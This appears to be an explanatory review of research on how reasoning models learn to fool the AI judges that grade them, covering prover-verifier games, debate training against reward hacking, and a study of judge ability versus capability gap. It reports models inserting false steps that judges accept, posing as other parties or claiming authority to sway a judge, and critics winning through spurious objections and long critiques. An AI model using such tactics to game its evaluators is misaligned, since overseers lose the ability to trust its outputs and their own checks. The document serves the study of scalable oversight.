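Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained the judge as well as the reasoner. They first trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones.

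The researchers then set up a game between this kind of model and a judge that had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. In each round, the judge first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The reasoner then trained against that judge in two roles. It received the most reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that the judge rated highly, and in the deceptive role, which the researchers call "sneaky", for incorrect solutions that the judge rated highly. The next round began with a fresh judge, whose training data included the solutions that had fooled the last one.

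In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A deceptive solution from the first round correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then included the false step 5 × 9 = 36.

The judges became harder to fool when the researchers attacked them with new models trained only to deceive. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a judge one hundredth the size of the reasoner. Attacks could still fool judges one thousandth its size until the fourth round. This result is much weaker than soundness, since other attacks might have worked.

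Readers under time pressure who had played no part in the training also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions over the rounds. By the end, they judged them as well as solutions from before the training, even though the model solved many more problems. They became worse at judging the deceptive solutions, whose flaws grew subtler, but that result comes from a pilot study with design faults.

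According to OpenAI, the helpful model gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Researchers call the accuracy lost by making solutions readable a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training one model to solve problems and a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker judge can check them.

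The judge's size also mattered. Training was unstable when the judge was a ten-thousandth of the reasoner's size. A judge as large as the reasoner did not become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because the reasoner could easily predict the mistakes of such a similar model.

This method needs known answers, because otherwise nobody could tell the judge which of its accepted solutions were wrong. The manager in the roads department could improve this way only if she learned, after every batch of reports, which of the bridges she had approved were unsafe.

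### A critic for a judge that never changes

Debate might protect a judge who gets no such corrections. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first evidence that training models to win debates makes judges more accurate. Their debaters argued about stories and had to defend assigned answers, half of which were wrong.

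In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the model choose its own answers to mathematics problems. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's verdicts replace people's ratings.

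The reasoner was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The reasoner started slightly below that rate but soon passed it.

In the baseline, the reasoner, Alice, wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. The judge gave eight verdicts, and Alice's reward was the share that accepted her answer. In debate, a critic, Bob, wrote a short critique before the judge decided. Bob's reward was 1 minus Alice's, so he gained whenever the judge rejected her answer. The same model played Alice and Bob and learned from both roles. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement and to train a third version for comparison.

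They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN count the right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong answers it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Judge B from the first section, who caught 6 of 10 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 90 right ones, scores 0.44. Kenton and colleagues defined reward hacking as a fall in this score during training.

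| What the reward depended on | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees Alice's solution | 72.6% | Judge's score and Alice's accuracy fall while her reward rises |
| Judge also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% | Judge's score stays stable for much longer, and accuracy stays near its peak |
| Known answers | 77.3% | No judge involved |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak accuracy and the peak accuracy with known answers, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed high, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

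Some of that stability may have come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. The comparison is also based on just three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with known answers. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because several attempts at the same problem are not independent evidence.

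In the baseline, Alice learned to add text in which she claimed authority or posed as someone else in the exchange. By 30% of the way through training, she posed as someone else in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates, Alice didn't develop these habits, though she still skipped steps.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The baseline went wrong sooner, and debate also held up less well than before. Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique had made no difference with the stronger judge, but with the weaker one it brought accuracy almost back to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Extra rounds of debate may therefore help mainly when the judge can do little alone.

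The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction because correct answers earned more reward, and her peak accuracy was about the same as usual. They call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to mislead might be harder to correct than one that had only been told to give wrong answers.

### When the critic hacks the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy collapsed. The successful runs limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words. By the end of training he still rarely conceded, although one version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He sometimes found real gaps, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems and used emphatic language.

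A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a more puzzling result. Their reasoner became more accurate at mathematics, and with a weak judge it did better when trained through debate than when trained without a critic. But the critic learned to raise spurious objections to correct solutions, and the judge rejected more and more of those solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model had nearly mastered the problems before training began, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited it to 768 tokens of reasoning. The published curves also come from a single run of each version.

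A reasoner can learn from an unreliable judge because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose a critic misleads the judge so badly that she accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Right answers are still rewarded four times as often, so training favors them. If she accepted 5% of both, training would favor neither. The outcome may depend on how completely the critic dominates the judge, which could explain why accuracy rose in one experiment and collapsed in the other.

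Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from Bob because they plan to use only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a defence attorney, who has to make the strongest case whether or not his client is guilty. Accepting dishonesty makes sense if the judge is used only to train Alice. But a critic who had learned to get sound designs rejected would be a problem for someone who wanted to use the judge's verdict on a particular bridge.

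### The judge's ability or the gap

The judge in these experiments was weaker than the reasoner, and weakening it further made hacking faster. But this both lowered the judge's ability and widened its gap with the reasoner, so we can't tell which mattered. Wang tried to separate the two in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026) by pairing different reasoners with different judges.

The two reasoners had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion. Wang trained 12 combinations on grade-school mathematics, with two to four runs of each. The judge read a problem and a solution and answered yes or no without writing out any reasoning. These are the results for the smaller reasoner:

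| Judge | Initial ability | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | Training steps until fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 17 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 49 |

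Initial ability is the chance that the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 would be guessing. To compare judges that began with different error rates, Wang calculated a fooled fraction:

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

F₀ is the false acceptance rate before training, and F is the rate at a later training step. For the Qwen2.5 3B judge, h ends at about 0.81, so training raised the false acceptance rate by about four fifths of the maximum possible increase. The last column gives the step at which h first stayed above 0.3.

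The hacks were mostly ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one, the larger reasoner correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted the solution.

Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test whether a judge with a bigger size advantage over the reasoner takes longer to fool. In both, the reasoner fooled the judge with the bigger advantage sooner. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was 6.3 times the size of the smaller reasoner, and the 7-billion-parameter one was 4.9 times the size of the larger reasoner, but the 3-billion-parameter judge was fooled 2.6 times sooner.

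Across the 12 combinations, the judge's own ability correlated more strongly than the gap with how badly the judge was fooled in the end. The correlation was −0.69 for ability (confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 for the gap, with an interval that included zero. But 12 combinations are too few to show that the two correlations differ. Ability also doesn't fully explain the results, since the two 7-billion-parameter judges began fairly close together and ended with false acceptance rates of 47% and 89%.

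The study provides little evidence about judges weaker than the reasoner. Only one judge was smaller than its reasoner, and it could solve nearly as many of the problems (58.5% versus 61%). It also came from a different model family. So the results don't contradict those of Kenton and colleagues, who studied a reasoner that surpassed its judge.

Training with judge rewards also improved these small models very little. No combination gained more than 4 percentage points in average accuracy on new problems. When the reward was based on known answers instead, the larger reasoner gained 5.4 points and the smaller one made no clear gain.

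### Which checks held up

A more capable judge slowed hacking and made it less severe, but didn't stop it. Averaging repeated verdicts didn't stop it either. Kenton and colleagues' baseline averaged eight verdicts and was still hacked, presumably because all eight shared the same weaknesses. Having the judge pick the better of two solutions didn't help. The reasoner hacked this judge faster than the baseline, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

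Having Alice write numbered steps also failed, even though step-by-step judging had helped strong judges assess olympiad solutions. Her accuracy peaked lower and fell faster, perhaps because the format left her less capacity for the mathematics.

Training on known answers protected accuracy most reliably, but in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment it produced solutions that people could hardly read. Retraining the judge on the solutions that fooled it kept solutions readable, but also required known answers. Debate with a limited critic was the only one of these methods that kept a fixed judge reliable for long without using known answers in training. However, the researchers used problems where they could measure accuracy to discover that they had to limit the critic, Bob.

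It isn't clear whether the critic has to learn alongside the reasoner. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, using a critic that didn't learn was no better than using no critic. But they cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by selecting the best of many attempts and found that improving the critic this way added little.

The judge can also limit what a good critic achieves. Kenton and colleagues used known answers to train Bob to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do it reasonably well. But he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

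All the debate training experiments that had a clear effect on hacking used mathematics problems with a single correct answer. Even after Bob exposed a bad step, the judge might have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer was wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones when a question has no single correct answer. A developer training a model to write good engineering reports would face that difficulty, and would also have no accuracy curve to show when the judge had begun to fail.
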